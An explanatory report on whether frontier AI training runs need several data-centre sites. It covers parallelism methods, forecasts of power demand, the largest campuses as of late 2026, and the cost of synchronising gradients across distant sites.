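# Training frontier AI models at one site or many: when the location of computing power matters

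## What does it mean to train one model at several sites?

Developers train a frontier AI model, one of the most capable of its day, in a single long computation called a training run. For most of the field's history, the chips used for a run were all in one data centre. Developers now spread some runs over several buildings, and a few over data centres that are far apart. A site here means one data centre or campus with its own power connection, so several buildings on one campus count as one site.

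Training at one site is simpler. *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, points out that each additional site brings network links that can fail, harder scheduling and another set of permits. A single campus can also run any training method, including those that need constant traffic among all the chips. Epoch AI therefore expects companies to link distant sites only when they have no other option. Electricity is the constraint that forces them to. *ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden and colleagues, 2026), a paper by engineers at Meta, says that gigawatt-scale demand and the limits of the grid compel the company to expand across regions. Distance between sites thus matters only when one site cannot get enough power soon enough, because otherwise a developer has little to gain from a second site.

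### Units

Researchers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. Training Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's language model with 405 billion parameters, took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Jordan calculates in *Distributed training* that one Nvidia H100, the chip Meta used, would need about 609 years to do this at full speed. Meta used 16,000 H100s and finished in 54 days.

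Power is measured in megawatts (MW) and gigawatts (GW), and one gigawatt is a thousand megawatts. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, equate 100 MW with the electricity supply of around 80,000 households, or about 800 households per megawatt. The largest training runs had already passed 100 MW by 2025. A gigawatt is on the scale of heavy industry. For example, the Maaden aluminium smelter, one of the facilities that use the most power in the world, is a 1.2 GW load.

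Bandwidth, the capacity of a network link, is measured in gigabits per second (Gbps). A good business internet line carries 10 Gbps, and the MAREA cable under the Atlantic carries as much as 20,000 such lines. Latency is the time a signal takes to arrive. Light takes about 5 microseconds (millionths of a second) to travel one kilometre through glass fibre, and adding fibres to a link increases its bandwidth without shortening that time.

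### One training step

A language model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, arranged in layers that turn a stretch of text into a prediction of what comes next. The text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training consists of many small corrections to the parameters, each called a step.

Hugging Face's *The Ultra-Scale Playbook*, a guide to training on large clusters, divides a training step into three parts. In the forward pass, the chips run a batch of text through the layers, first to last, to produce predictions. In the backward pass, they work from the last layer to the first to compute the gradient, which lists how a small change in each parameter would alter the error. The update then shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and the next batch runs through the updated model.

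Recent batches hold between 4 million and 60 million tokens. Meta trained the first Llama on 1.4 trillion tokens in batches of about 4 million, or some 350,000 steps. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, trained on 14 trillion tokens in batches of about 60 million, or more than 230,000 steps. The steps must run in sequence because each starts from the parameters the last one produced, so extra chips can only speed up the work within a step. A developer can give those chips more to do by enlarging the batch, but past the critical batch size, more data per step brings sharply diminishing returns.

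Chips working on the same training step must exchange results, partly because a large model doesn't fit in one chip's memory. Hugging Face estimates that a 405-billion-parameter model needs about 6,480 gigabytes for its parameters, its gradient and the running records used in the update. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so storing all this takes 81 chips before the model processes any text, and each chip's part of the model is useless without the rest. Chips must also exchange results to keep copies of the model the same. If two complete copies process different text, they compute different gradients, and unless they combine these before the update, they diverge into two different models.

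### Tensor, pipeline and data parallelism

Tensor parallelism splits the work within each layer. Most of that work is multiplication by large tables of numbers, and several chips can each take a slice of every table. The chips must assemble their partial results before and after each block of calculations, in every layer, in both the forward and backward passes. *How to Parallelize a Transformer for Training*, a chapter of Google DeepMind's online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, describes these exchanges as being on the critical path, which means that computing stops until they finish. On Google's own chips, the method stops being worthwhile beyond 8 to 16 chips for most models.

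Expert parallelism has the same drawback. It is used for mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only a few of many specialised blocks, or "experts", spread across different chips. Each layer of experts has to send tokens to the right chips and collect the results. NVIDIA keeps both sorts of traffic inside a single rack of 72 chips, where each chip has 1.8 terabytes per second (14,400 Gbps) of bandwidth, compared with 800 Gbps beyond the rack.

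Pipeline parallelism splits a model between layers. One group of chips holds the first layers, another group holds the next, and only the intermediate results at the boundary pass between them, which is little data. But the later groups sit idle until those results reach them, and the early groups sit idle while the backward pass is still in the later layers. Engineers call this idle time a bubble. They shrink it by splitting the batch into microbatches that go through the groups one after another. This requires more transfers, because each microbatch crosses each boundary once in the forward pass and once in the backward pass.

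Data parallelism leaves the model whole. Each group of chips holds a full copy (itself divided among the group's chips by the other methods), processes its share of the batch and then averages its gradient with the rest. If group *i* handles $B_i$ of the batch's $B$ tokens and finds the average gradient $g_i$, the gradient for the whole batch is

$$g = \sum_i \frac{B_i}{B}\, g_i$$

Apart from rounding, the update equals the one a single group would have made with the whole batch. A developer who splits a run this way and synchronises at every step may therefore lose time but does not lose model quality.

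### Where to cut between sites

Hardly anyone disputes that tensor and expert parallelism are unworkable over long links. In *CrossPipe*, a study from ETH Zürich, Chen, Kubicek and colleagues (2025) rule out both methods because they require communication at every layer, which leaves pipeline and data parallelism as candidates.

The case for data parallelism starts from timing. The copies need one exchange per step, and most of it can happen while the chips are still computing, since the gradient of the last layers is ready long before the backward pass reaches the first. The volume is also independent of the batch. For each parameter of a dense model (one in which every token uses every parameter) the backward pass costs 4 FLOP per token, while synchronisation moves about 4 bytes whether the batch is large or small. Set the two times side by side and the size of the model cancels out. How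 To Scale Your Model finds that computing takes longer than communicating, and can hide it, as long as

$$B_{\text{cluster}} > \frac{C}{W}$$

where $B_{\text{cluster}}$ is the number of tokens per step that each cluster handles, $C$ is a chip's speed in FLOP per second and $W$ the bandwidth, in bytes per second, that each chip has to the outside. For Google's TPU v5p chips, on the ordinary data-centre network that joins one cluster of up to 8,960 chips to another, the threshold is about 71,000 tokens. Batches of several million clear it with ease. A link with a tenth of the bandwidth raises the threshold tenfold, and the formula leaves out latency, which grows with distance.

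*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta ran data parallelism across the longest network paths because it tolerates the most delay. Li and colleagues describe the arrangement that replaced it, which Meta has used on 100,000 chips since it trained Llama 4. Data parallelism runs between buildings, pipeline parallelism runs between zones of one building, and tensor and expert parallelism stay inside a zone. Only 11.3% of all traffic crosses between buildings.

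Some researchers prefer pipeline parallelism between data centres. Chen and colleagues conclude that it is generally the better choice, and *GeoPipe* (2025) also favours it because its traffic is light and predictable. The main argument is that it sends less data. For Llama 3 405B, by Chen and colleagues' figures, the gradient holds about 24 times as many numbers as the copies of the model send over a pipeline boundary when each passes one sequence of text across. For DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model, the ratio is 182. These ratios somewhat overstate the pipeline's advantage, because the boundary carries that load again for every microbatch. Chen and colleagues also show that under a standard schedule the delays of successive crossings add up, and much of their paper is about reordering the work to prevent this. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025),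 drawing on earlier work by Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, offers the rule that data parallelism does better where latency is the limit, while pipeline or tensor parallelism does better where bandwidth is the limit.

Mixture-of-experts models are the serious complication because frontier training has converged on them, according to NVIDIA. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion for any one token. The copies must exchange the gradient for all 671 billion, but the exchange can overlap with the computation for only 37 billion. By the textbook's formula, this raises the threshold about 18-fold, to roughly 1.3 million tokens per cluster. A batch of 60 million tokens could then keep about 46 such clusters busy, compared with about 840 for a dense model. Consistent with this, Li and colleagues found in tests that data parallelism is the better outermost split for dense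 models, but pipeline parallelism overtakes it as the number of experts grows.

Data parallelism is still the natural place to start. Each site keeps a complete model, whereas a pipeline sends every token through all the sites in turn and stops if one drops out. A developer can also give sites of unequal size shares of the batch in proportion to their capacity. The copies can synchronise less often than once per step, as in DiLoCo and related low-communication methods. Kryś and colleagues call it an open question whether pipeline or tensor parallelism allows a similar reduction in communication.

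### Three degrees of spread

The overhead of splitting a training run depends on how the machines are connected. It is smallest between buildings on one campus, where Chen and colleagues consider it negligible. It is larger between distant sites that belong to one company, which can lay or lease fibre to link them, and largest between computers with many owners on the public internet. In their survey of the field, *Beyond A Single AI Cluster*, Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) give an idea of the connections available there.

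| Spread | Distance | Latency | Bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings on one campus | A few kilometres at most | Up to 10 microseconds (Chen and colleagues) | 800 Gbps per port |
| Distant sites, one owner | Up to about 40 km | 10–200 microseconds (Chen and colleagues) | 200 Gbps per port |
| Distant sites, one owner | More than 200 km | 100 microseconds to several milliseconds (Li and colleagues) | An eighth, or less, of what the machines could send |
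| Many owners, public internet | Up to intercontinental | Up to 200 milliseconds, US to Australia (Dong and colleagues) | Can fall below 10 Gbps |

The bandwidth column understates the gap, because the data-centre figure is for one port among thousands, while the internet figure is for a participant's whole connection. Epoch AI calculates that in one second, a 10 Gbps line with a latency of 100 milliseconds could transmit the gradient of a model with at most 560 million parameters. Llama 3.1 405B is more than 700 times that size.

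Real projects do not always fit one row. Meta's *Building Prometheus* (2026) describes a 1 GW cluster that will occupy several data centre buildings in what the company calls a single larger region. Buildings in one Meta region can be between tens of kilometres and about 100 km apart, so the cluster's buildings may not all be on one campus.

### "Distributed" and "decentralised"

Writers on this subject use "distributed" and "decentralised" in different ways. To engineers, "distributed training" has long meant training on more than one chip, and both Hugging Face and Jordan use it that way. Kryś and colleagues observe that every frontier run is distributed in that sense. They propose to keep "distributed" for physically distant pools of chips under one coordinator, and "decentralised" for training on computers that a community contributes, with no central coordinator. Epoch AI, however, applies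 "decentralized" to a network of 23 sites that one company would run. Dong and colleagues use it for both kinds of training, which they call "organizational" and "community-driven".

Two plainer terms avoid this confusion. *Multi-site training* is one run spread over distant sites that a single company controls, usually with dedicated fibre between them. *Internet-scale training* is one run on computers that belong to many owners and communicate over ordinary internet connections. The terms distinguish runs by who owns the computers and how they are connected. The absence of a coordinator would be a poor test because, by Kryś and colleagues' own account, no training protocol had become fully decentralised by 2025.

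## Can single campuses supply the power that the largest runs need?

At the end of 2026, one campus could still power any training run that outsiders know of. The largest known run drew somewhat more than 100 MW, while two American campuses each had over 1,000 MW for computing equipment alone. By 2030, one campus may not be enough. One prominent forecast puts a single run at 4 GW or more by then, while the largest campus in Epoch AI's database of current and planned sites will have about 2.3 GW of computing equipment when it is complete. Developers will have to split their largest runs if the power those runs need outgrows what a single campus can supply.

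### Two forecasts of demand

In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) gathered public data on 500 AI supercomputers, defined as systems on one contiguous campus that can support large training runs. They fitted growth curves to the 57 systems that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they started up between 2019 and early 2025. The power needs of these leading systems doubled every year, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.6 to 2.2 times. Two other trends they measured imply roughly the same rate, since computing performance rose 2.5-fold a year and performance per watt rose 1.34-fold. The leading system in 2019, the US government's Summit, needed 13 MW, while the leader in March 2025, xAI's Colossus cluster in Memphis, needed about 300 MW.

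If the trend continues, the leading machine will need 1 GW in June 2027, 2 GW in June 2028 and 9 GW in June 2030. The 2030 machine would contain two million chips, and its hardware would cost about $200 billion. Pilz and colleagues thought the chips and money would probably be available but that power would be the main constraint, since 9 GW is the output of nine nuclear reactors and far more than any existing industrial facility uses.

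EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025) forecasts the power of the largest run, which need not fill the largest machine. EPRI is a research institute for the electricity sector, and it worked with Epoch AI's data. Its model rests on one relation between annual growth factors:

$$\text{growth in power} = \frac{\text{growth in training computation}}{\text{growth in duration} \times \text{growth in energy efficiency}}$$

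A longer run spreads the same work over more days and so needs fewer chips at once. More efficient chips do the same work with less electricity. With computation growing fourfold a year, run durations by 26% and chip efficiency by 40%, the power needed grows by 4 / (1.26 × 1.4), or about 2.3 times a year, which is close to the historical rate.

EPRI assumed that computation would keep growing 4.2-fold a year to 2030 and that efficiency would improve by 33–52% a year. The higher figure allows for a switch to less precise, 8-bit arithmetic. It expected the duration of runs to grow by only 10–20% a year. Many frontier runs already last about 100 days, and a run that started later with better chips and methods would overtake one lasting more than 14 or 15 months. Because developers can lengthen their runs less than before, EPRI's model projects a greater need for power. Random draws from these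 ranges gave power growth of 2.6 times a year, with most results between 2.2 and 2.9. Starting from about 100 MW in early 2025, the largest runs would need 1–2 GW by 2028 and 4–16 GW by 2030.

EPRI acknowledges that the model's three growth rates affect one another. If training runs stop getting longer, developers may accept slower growth in computation instead of building bigger clusters, and if chips become more efficient, developers may train larger models. EPRI also acknowledges that the model ignores limits on supply. At the top of the range, one training cluster would take more than 1% of all American generating capacity, and EPRI considers the higher growth rates less likely to be achievable. It is also almost certain that the fourfold growth of computation will slow by the 2030s, according to EPRI.

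### Have the runs kept up with the forecasts?

Recent estimates for individual runs show less growth than either curve would suggest. *Power & grid demand*, an online dashboard that republishes Epoch AI's estimates, lists GPT-4.5 at about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP and its successor GPT-5 at about 6 × 10²⁵. OpenAI appears to have trained the later model with about a sixth of the computation. The largest run on the dashboard is xAI's Grok 4, from 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

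The power used by the largest training runs has lagged in the same way. Poleg's *Frontier training power draw* tracks the highest power estimate in Epoch AI's database of models, which was still somewhat over 100 MW in August 2026. That is about 20 times the power used for GPT-3 in 2020, so the maximum has grown roughly 1.65 times a year. At EPRI's growth rates, the largest run should have reached between 330 and 490 MW by that month.

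Part of this gap may come from secrecy. The record changes only when someone can estimate a new run's power use, and EPRI notes that some developers disclose too little to allow an estimate. Developers also rarely publish start dates, so even complete data would lag months behind the runs in progress. A 300 MW run could have taken place without appearing in the record. Still, the figures provide no public evidence that any developer has outgrown a single campus.

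Better algorithms reduce the power needed to train a model of a given ability, but developers have generally used the savings to train better models. EPRI cites DeepSeek-V3, which matched or beat Llama 3.1 405B on benchmarks after a training run that used about a tenth of the computation and drew only about 3 MW. By one estimate EPRI quotes, better algorithms had been cutting the computation needed for a given result to a third every year for a decade, yet developers kept increasing the size of their largest runs over the same period. GPT-5 shows that they don't do so in every generation, but it is one model, and a company that holds back once can scale up again with the next.

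A developer's largest run often uses only part of the developer's chips. Pilz and colleagues found that the leading company-owned machines had about ten times the performance that the largest runs of their time required, not counting the experiments that precede a run. At that ratio, a 9 GW machine in 2030 would be far larger than any single run needed. But xAI's Grok 3 run seems to have occupied most or all of Colossus, since it used at least 100,000 H100s and the machine had a peak capacity of about 150 MW.

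Companies also use their chips to run experiments, train smaller models and serve users, not just for their largest training runs. According to EPRI, OpenAI and Google have reported using similar amounts of power for training and inference (running finished models). Amazon and Anthropic plan a campus that could reportedly support one enormous training run, but Amazon may use it for other work if no such run is needed. Campus power is therefore a better measure of how much power developers could devote to one run than of how much they need for it.

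### The largest campuses in November 2026

Epoch AI maintains the most detailed public database of these sites. Its researchers look for cooling equipment in satellite images and combine what they find with permits and company statements. They report IT power, the capacity available to chips, servers and other computing equipment. Cooling and other overheads usually bring a facility's total power to 1.2 to 1.4 times its IT power (Epoch AI, *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, 2026). The forecasts by Pilz and colleagues and by EPRI include that overhead, so a campus with 1 GW of IT power counts as 1.2–1.4 GW in them.

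The table gives IT power in megawatts. Present values come from the database's 23 November 2026 update except where noted, and planned values come from Epoch AI's September and early November projections.

| Campus | Owner | IT power now | Planned IT power | Projected date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1,246 | 1,531 | Early 2027 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | 1,037 | 1,925 | 2028 |
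| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | 824 | 843 | November 2026 |
| Prometheus | Meta | 676 | 854 | January 2027 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 | – | – |
| Fairwater Wisconsin | Microsoft | 369 (May 2026) | 2,263 | Mid-2028 |
| Stargate New Mexico | – | Under construction | 1,750 | 2028 |
| Hyperion | Meta | Under construction | 1,632 | 2028 |

SpaceXAI is the company that earlier sources call xAI. The ranking has changed quickly. In September Colossus 2 led with 946 MW, and no campus had reached a gigawatt of IT power. By 6 November New Carlisle had overtaken it with 1,037 MW, and by 23 November Epoch AI had raised its figure for Colossus 2 by 300 MW. The extra power may not have been added in those two weeks, because Epoch AI updates its milestones intermittently, as new images and filings appear. The estimates are also uncertain, and Epoch AI expects four in five of them to fall within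 a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

These campuses have grown faster than Pilz and colleagues projected. They projected that the leading machine would need 600 MW in June 2026, including cooling. Colossus 2 then had 946 MW of IT power, or between 1.1 and 1.3 GW with cooling. By November its total was around 1.5–1.7 GW, a level the projection does not reach until early 2028. The comparison slightly overstates the campuses' lead, because Epoch AI, as a rule of thumb, counts buildings within 10 km of each other as one data centre, whether or not a network joins them. A campus's owner may also share its chips with other companies. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* lists Anthropic, the software company Cursor and SpaceXAI itself as users of that site.

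Growth in a campus's power also understates growth in what it can train, because newer chips do more computing per megawatt. Epoch AI found that after August 2024 the record for computing capacity at one site doubled every seven months, while the record for power doubled every ten. In early 2025 Colossus 1 had 278 MW and the equivalent of 200,000 H100s. Colossus 2 now has 1,246 MW and the equivalent of 1,475,000 H100s, or about 65% more computing per megawatt. Abilene has a fifth less power than New Carlisle but about a quarter more computing capacity.

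If the largest training runs had grown 4.2-fold a year since Grok 3's release in February 2025, a run in November 2026 would need about 12 times as much computation as Grok 3 did. Colossus 2 has nearly 15 times the computing capacity, in H100-equivalents, of the 100,000 chips that trained Grok 3. This one campus could therefore have completed even a run that large in about as many days as Grok 3 took, provided that its three users gave the whole campus over to it.

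### When would one campus reach 10 GW?

Ten gigawatts is a useful mark because it is near the top of the trend for leading machines in 2030 and near the middle of EPRI's range for a single run. It is also close to the 11 GW that New York City uses at its peak. A campus with $P$ gigawatts that doubles its power every $T$ months reaches the mark after

$$t = T \log_2 \frac{10}{P}$$

months. The answer depends much more on the doubling time than on the starting point.

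| Starting point (IT power) | Doubling time | Reaches 10 GW |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 GW, September 2026 | 12 months | Early 2030 |
| 1.25 GW, November 2026 | 12 months | Late 2029 |
| 1.25 GW, November 2026 | 10 months | Spring 2029 |
| 1.25 GW, November 2026 | 20 months | Late 2031 |

The ten-month doubling time is the pace since mid-2024, when the record was 237 MW. Epoch AI calculated it from six successive records, including two expansions at New Carlisle that broke the site's own record, and gives a 90% confidence interval of 8 to 13 months. The 20-month doubling time comes from construction plans. Expansions at New Carlisle and Colossus 2 roughly follow the old trend into early 2027, but the three records expected in 2028 have about half the power that the trend predicts. When Epoch AI fitted a line with a bend to all eleven records, the bend fell between the measured records and the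 planned ones, and growth after it was 1.5 times a year.

They call this weak evidence of a slowdown, and it is weaker still for the years after 2028. The database includes a planned site only when construction has begun and completion is reasonably likely. Epoch AI (2025) found that builders can finish a gigawatt-scale data centre in two years or less. A campus for 2030 therefore need not break ground before 2028, so its absence from the database in 2026 is little evidence that it won't be built. The plans for 2028 are more informative, because most sites that could set a record by then should already be in the database.

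Developers have announced larger campuses than they are building. Crusoe, a data-centre developer, has said that its 1.8 GW project in Wyoming could eventually grow to 10 GW. OpenAI's Stargate programme also has a target of 10 GW and had about 7 GW of planned capacity by May 2026 (Quartz, 2026), but these totals cover several sites, including Abilene and New Mexico. The five largest campuses in Epoch AI's list each have a planned capacity of 2.3 GW or less.

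Such plans can slip, though the short-term record is fairly good. In September, Epoch AI projected 1,037 MW at New Carlisle for mid-October, and the campus reached that level by 6 November. It projected 843 MW at Abilene for the start of November and found 824. Prometheus fell further behind. Epoch AI projected 785 MW there by the end of October but estimated 676 in late November, less than it had projected for 1 October. Abilene is also fairly close to an older target. In August 2025, EPRI recorded a plan for 1.2 GW there by 2026, and the current 824 MW comes to between 1.0 and 1.15 GW with cooling included.

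Three campuses over two months are a small sample, and all three were nearly finished, whereas projects due in 2028 have more time to go wrong. Epoch AI estimates that four out of five of its dates are accurate to within six months, but that margin covers errors in dating as well as construction delays.

These plans are enough for 2028. Fairwater Wisconsin, at 2,263 MW of IT power, will need about 2.7 GW in total, while EPRI estimates that the largest run will need 1–2 GW. If the largest campus's power then grows at the slower rate of 1.5 times a year, one campus will have about 5 GW of IT power by mid-2030, or 6 GW with cooling. That covers only the lower part of EPRI's range of 4–16 GW. If it instead doubles every ten months again, one campus will cover nearly the whole range. So a single campus becomes too small around 2030 only if runs grow at least as fast as EPRI's middle estimates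 and campuses grow more slowly than they have since 2024.

### What limits one site

In 2024 John Ketchum, head of NextEra, the largest American utility, said that some sites could readily take one gigawatt but that accommodating five would "take some work", according to Epoch AI. Mark Zuckerberg later said that Meta would probably build bigger clusters if it could get the energy.

The wait for a grid connection is the most immediate obstacle. A grid operator has to study how a large new customer would affect its lines and substations, and the requests form a queue. By Epoch AI's figures, requests of 200 MW or more take over 55 months to process, more than twice as long as building the campus. A developer who applied when construction began would wait more than two years for power after the building was finished.

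Transmission lines limit how much power a single campus can receive. The most powerful corridors in the United States, with two 765-kilovolt circuits, carry only 6–7 GW over long distances. A 10 GW campus would need more than one such corridor or large power stations nearby, and most locations have neither. The limit is higher in China, India and the European Union, which have high-voltage direct-current links, some of which carry over 10 GW.

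Very large loads can also destabilise a grid. Operators must constantly balance generation and consumption, and a 10 GW campus would use more power than some states do. Epoch AI considers the load during a training run fairly predictable, but the load from research and inference run on the same chips afterwards fluctuates much more. A grid that serves such a campus needs extra equipment and closer coordination. The blackout in Spain in April 2025 showed how severe a failure of grid stability can be.

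Utilities also have a financial reason for caution. To serve one huge customer, they must build lines and substations that take decades to pay off. If demand for AI falls, or a young company such as OpenAI goes bankrupt, the utility is left with a stranded asset, meaning equipment that nobody needs. Epoch AI expects utilities to prefer several smaller contracts in different regions, because it is easier to find new customers for a few hundred megawatts than for several gigawatts. This favors many sites even where the grid could support one. The case is stronger because spare capacity at existing power plants is also spread across regions.

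Memphis shows how these limits affect a local utility. xAI's first cluster drew 150 MW, which EPRI puts at 5% of the utility's peak demand. That implies a peak of about 3 GW for the whole service area. Colossus 2 alone, with its cooling, now needs about half that much. When xAI announced its expansion, the utility's chief executive welcomed it but told Fortune (2025) that he had to deal with "the physical realities of what our utility system can provide".

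### Building quickly and generating power on site

xAI responded to these limits by generating most of its own electricity. Engineers call such power "behind the meter", because it reaches the data centre without passing through the utility's network. Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2* counts about 1,300 MW of generating capacity for Colossus 2, with more under construction, and about 198 MW at the older site. Only Colossus 1 has a grid supply, of 300 MW. Measured AI's *xAI's Colossus Cluster* agrees that two of the company's three data centres run entirely off the grid, on a gas plant that xAI built across the state line in Mississippi.

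In 2025 Epoch AI knew of no planned AI data centre with more than one gigawatt of off-grid generation. It considered anything larger difficult because it would need major infrastructure, such as a large gas pipeline. The Mississippi plant exceeded one gigawatt within about a year. The plant also let xAI build quickly. SemiAnalysis, which studies the chip and data-centre industries, calculates that xAI built in six months what took Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI 15 months.

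Some of that speed came from the choice of state. Residents of Memphis had complained about pollution from gas turbines at the first site, and environmental and civil rights groups took legal action over turbines that they said had no permits. In July 2025, xAI bought a former power plant in Southaven, Mississippi, six miles from Colossus 2, and the state's regulators allowed it to run turbines there for a year without a permit, according to Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed*. Other developers cannot count on having a more lenient regulator nearby. On-site generation also did not remove every delay. Data Center Frontier's *xAI’s AI Factories* describes power infrastructure at the company's sites as lagging behind the demand for computing.

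New Carlisle is stronger evidence because Measured AI describes it as dependent on the utility grid. Its IT power rose from 398 MW in June 2025 to 910 MW in March 2026 and passed a gigawatt in the autumn. It kept pace with Colossus 2 without a private gas plant. A 55-month queue therefore does not stop a developer who secured a connection early or chose a place with spare capacity. It is much less clear how many such places remain. EPRI suggests that developers still plan very large single campuses because they have not yet used up the sites with good grid connections.

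Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) found that the largest proposals of 2025 were multi-gigawatt campuses whose developers intended to build and run their own off-grid power supply. The same was true of the largest proposals in the first half of 2026, according to Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data centers* (2026), although plans that combine grid power with on-site generation became more common overall. These off-grid plans are hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's 2025 description of off-grid generation as a stopgap that developers meant to replace with a grid connection.

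A campus with its own power stations avoids the queue for a grid connection, puts no strain on the grid and leaves no utility with a stranded asset. But the developer takes on the cost and the risk, and must obtain the turbines, gas and permits. A campus with 10 GW of IT power would need at least 12 GW of generation, about nine times what xAI has at Colossus 2, and a gas supply to match. No developer has built anything of that size. Epoch AI expected in 2025 that companies would stay with single sites up to about 1 GW and would prefer networks of sites above 10 GW. Two campuses have since passed 1 GW, and developers plan single sites of more than 2 GW for 2028. Between that size and 10 GW, developers may start to find that they can get a second site sooner than more power at the first.

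## What does distance cost if sites synchronise at every step?

Epoch AI calculates that 23 sites joined by 4,800 km of fibre could train one model with at most 5% more training time and less than 1% more construction spending. Synchronising at every step doesn't change the model's quality, so the main effects of distance are longer training and higher spending. The calculation depends on batches of 1.1 billion tokens, more than ten times the size DeepSeek used in 2026, and it appears to omit the most expensive part of the network. With smaller batches, distance could add about 25% to training time if the chips sit idle during every exchange, but only a few per cent if they keep computing. The network would still cost only about 1% as much as the cluster.

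### Epoch AI's 10 GW design

The 2025 design places data centres beside gas power plants with spare capacity in the eastern United States. Each site has between 300 and 800 MW. Together they hold about 3.7 million Nvidia chips, in about 51,000 racks of 72. At 30% of their peak speed, the chips would perform 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days, about 100 times the computation used to train Grok 4.

Epoch AI imagined using this cluster to train a mixture-of-experts model with 72 trillion parameters, 4 trillion of them active for each token, on 2,000 trillion tokens. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, the largest model whose training details Epoch AI knew, has 2 trillion parameters and trained on over 30 trillion tokens. A real 10 GW cluster would spend much of its time on reinforcement learning and on generating training data, but Epoch AI left these out to make the test harder, since they are easier to spread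 across sites.

With 1.1 billion tokens in each batch, the run takes about 1.8 million steps. Spread over 100 days, that is 4.8 seconds per step. The sites must then exchange gradients before the next step can begin. Epoch AI wants this to take no more than 5% of the step, even if the chips do nothing in the meantime:

$$t_{\text{sync}} \approx 5\ \mu\text{s/km} \times L + \frac{N b}{W} \;\le\; 0.05\, t_{\text{step}}$$

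Here $L$ is the length of the fibre in kilometres, $N$ the number of parameters, $b$ the number of bits that describe each parameter's adjustment, and $W$ the bandwidth between neighbouring sites in bits per second. The first term is the travel time of light, and the second is the time to send the data into the fibre.

For 4,800 km, the first term is 0.024 seconds. The gradient has 72 trillion numbers of 16 bits each, or about 1.15 petabits (one petabit is a million gigabits). Sending it at 6 petabits per second (Pbps) takes 0.19 seconds. The total is about 0.22 seconds, or 4.5% of a step, so a 100-day run would take about four and a half days longer.

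### How 23 sites add up their gradients

Epoch AI uses a method called a ring all-reduce, in which the sites form a loop and each one exchanges data only with its two neighbours. This keeps the traffic from growing with every site added, as it would if each site sent its whole gradient to the 22 others.

1. Each site divides its gradient into 23 parts. A different site is responsible for completing each part.
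2. For any one part, the sites farthest from the responsible site start by sending their numbers towards it, around both sides of the loop. Each site along the way adds its own numbers and passes on the sum.
3. The responsible site adds the two incoming sums to its own numbers, which completes the total for that part.
4. It sends the total back around both sides, and every site keeps a copy.

All 23 parts go through these steps at the same time, so every link is busy in both directions. Each link carries slightly less than one full gradient each way, however many sites there are. The numbers travel half the ring inwards and the totals travel half the ring outwards, so distance adds a delay of one trip around the ring.

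Several smaller delays barely change the result. Epoch AI allows 28 microseconds for the switches at each site, which adds up to less than a millisecond around the ring. With a thousand sites, the total would be 28 milliseconds, longer than the light's travel time. Transmission errors would force about one packet to be resent per exchange, adding roughly a millisecond. The servers also have enough network capacity. The smallest site has about 44 Pbps in its racks, and its two links need 12 Pbps.

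Uneven computing speed could be more serious. Epoch AI's rule assumes that all sites finish their share of the batch at the same time. In a synchronised run every site waits for the slowest, so one site running 5% slow would add as much time as the rule allows for all synchronisation.

### Changing one input at a time

Each row of the table changes one of Epoch AI's inputs and keeps the rest. Only the first row's results are published estimates, and the others are arithmetic. The last column assumes that computing stops during each exchange.

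| Change | Step | Synchronisation | Added training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8 s | 0.22 s | 4.5% |
| 94.4-million-token batch | 0.41 s | 0.22 s | 53% |
| 63-million-token batch | 0.27 s | 0.22 s | 79% |
| 20,000 km ring | 4.8 s | 0.29 s | 6% |
| Dense model with 4 trillion parameters | 4.8 s | 0.03 s | 0.7% |
| 200 Tbps per link | 4.8 s | 5.8 s | 122% |
| 10 Gbps per link | 4.8 s | 32 hours | Over 6,000 years |

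Distance has little effect. A ring of 20,000 km, half the Earth's circumference, adds less than 0.08 seconds to each exchange. Meeting Epoch AI's 5% limit would then require about 8 Pbps of bandwidth instead of 6.

Bandwidth matters far more. At 200 terabits per second (Tbps), the full capacity of the MAREA cable under the Atlantic, each exchange takes longer than the computing that precedes it. On an ordinary 10 Gbps business line, one exchange takes 32 hours, so no developer could train this model over the internet while synchronising at every step.

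The links need so much capacity because the model uses a mixture-of-experts design. A dense model with 4 trillion parameters would need roughly the same computation, but its gradient would be one-eighteenth the size.

Among realistic choices, batch size has the largest effect on how much time synchronisation adds. DeepSeek-V3 trained with batches of up to 63 million tokens. With batches of that size, the 10 GW run would need 32 million steps of 0.27 seconds each, and synchronisation would add about 80% to the training time. Batches have grown since then. *Towards joint scaling laws with optimal batch size schedules* (Li, Bu and Xu, 2026) lists a maximum of 94.4 million tokens for DeepSeek's 2026 Pro model, and with batches of that size synchronisation would still add 53%.

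More bandwidth cannot fully compensate for small batches, because light still needs 0.024 seconds to travel around the ring. For batches below about 110 million tokens, that delay alone takes more than 5% of a step. With 6 Pbps links, the smallest batch that meets the 5% limit is about 1 billion tokens, which leaves the design a margin of only a tenth.

These percentages are worst cases, because chips can keep computing during much of the exchange. The backward pass takes about two-thirds of a step. If the sites start sending gradients as soon as the first ones are ready, and the network and chips don't slow each other down, the delay with DeepSeek-V3's batch falls from 79% to about 13%. A developer who splits each site's share into microbatches will overlap less of the exchange with computation, since the gradient is incomplete until the last microbatch reaches its backward pass.

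### How well is the critical batch size known?

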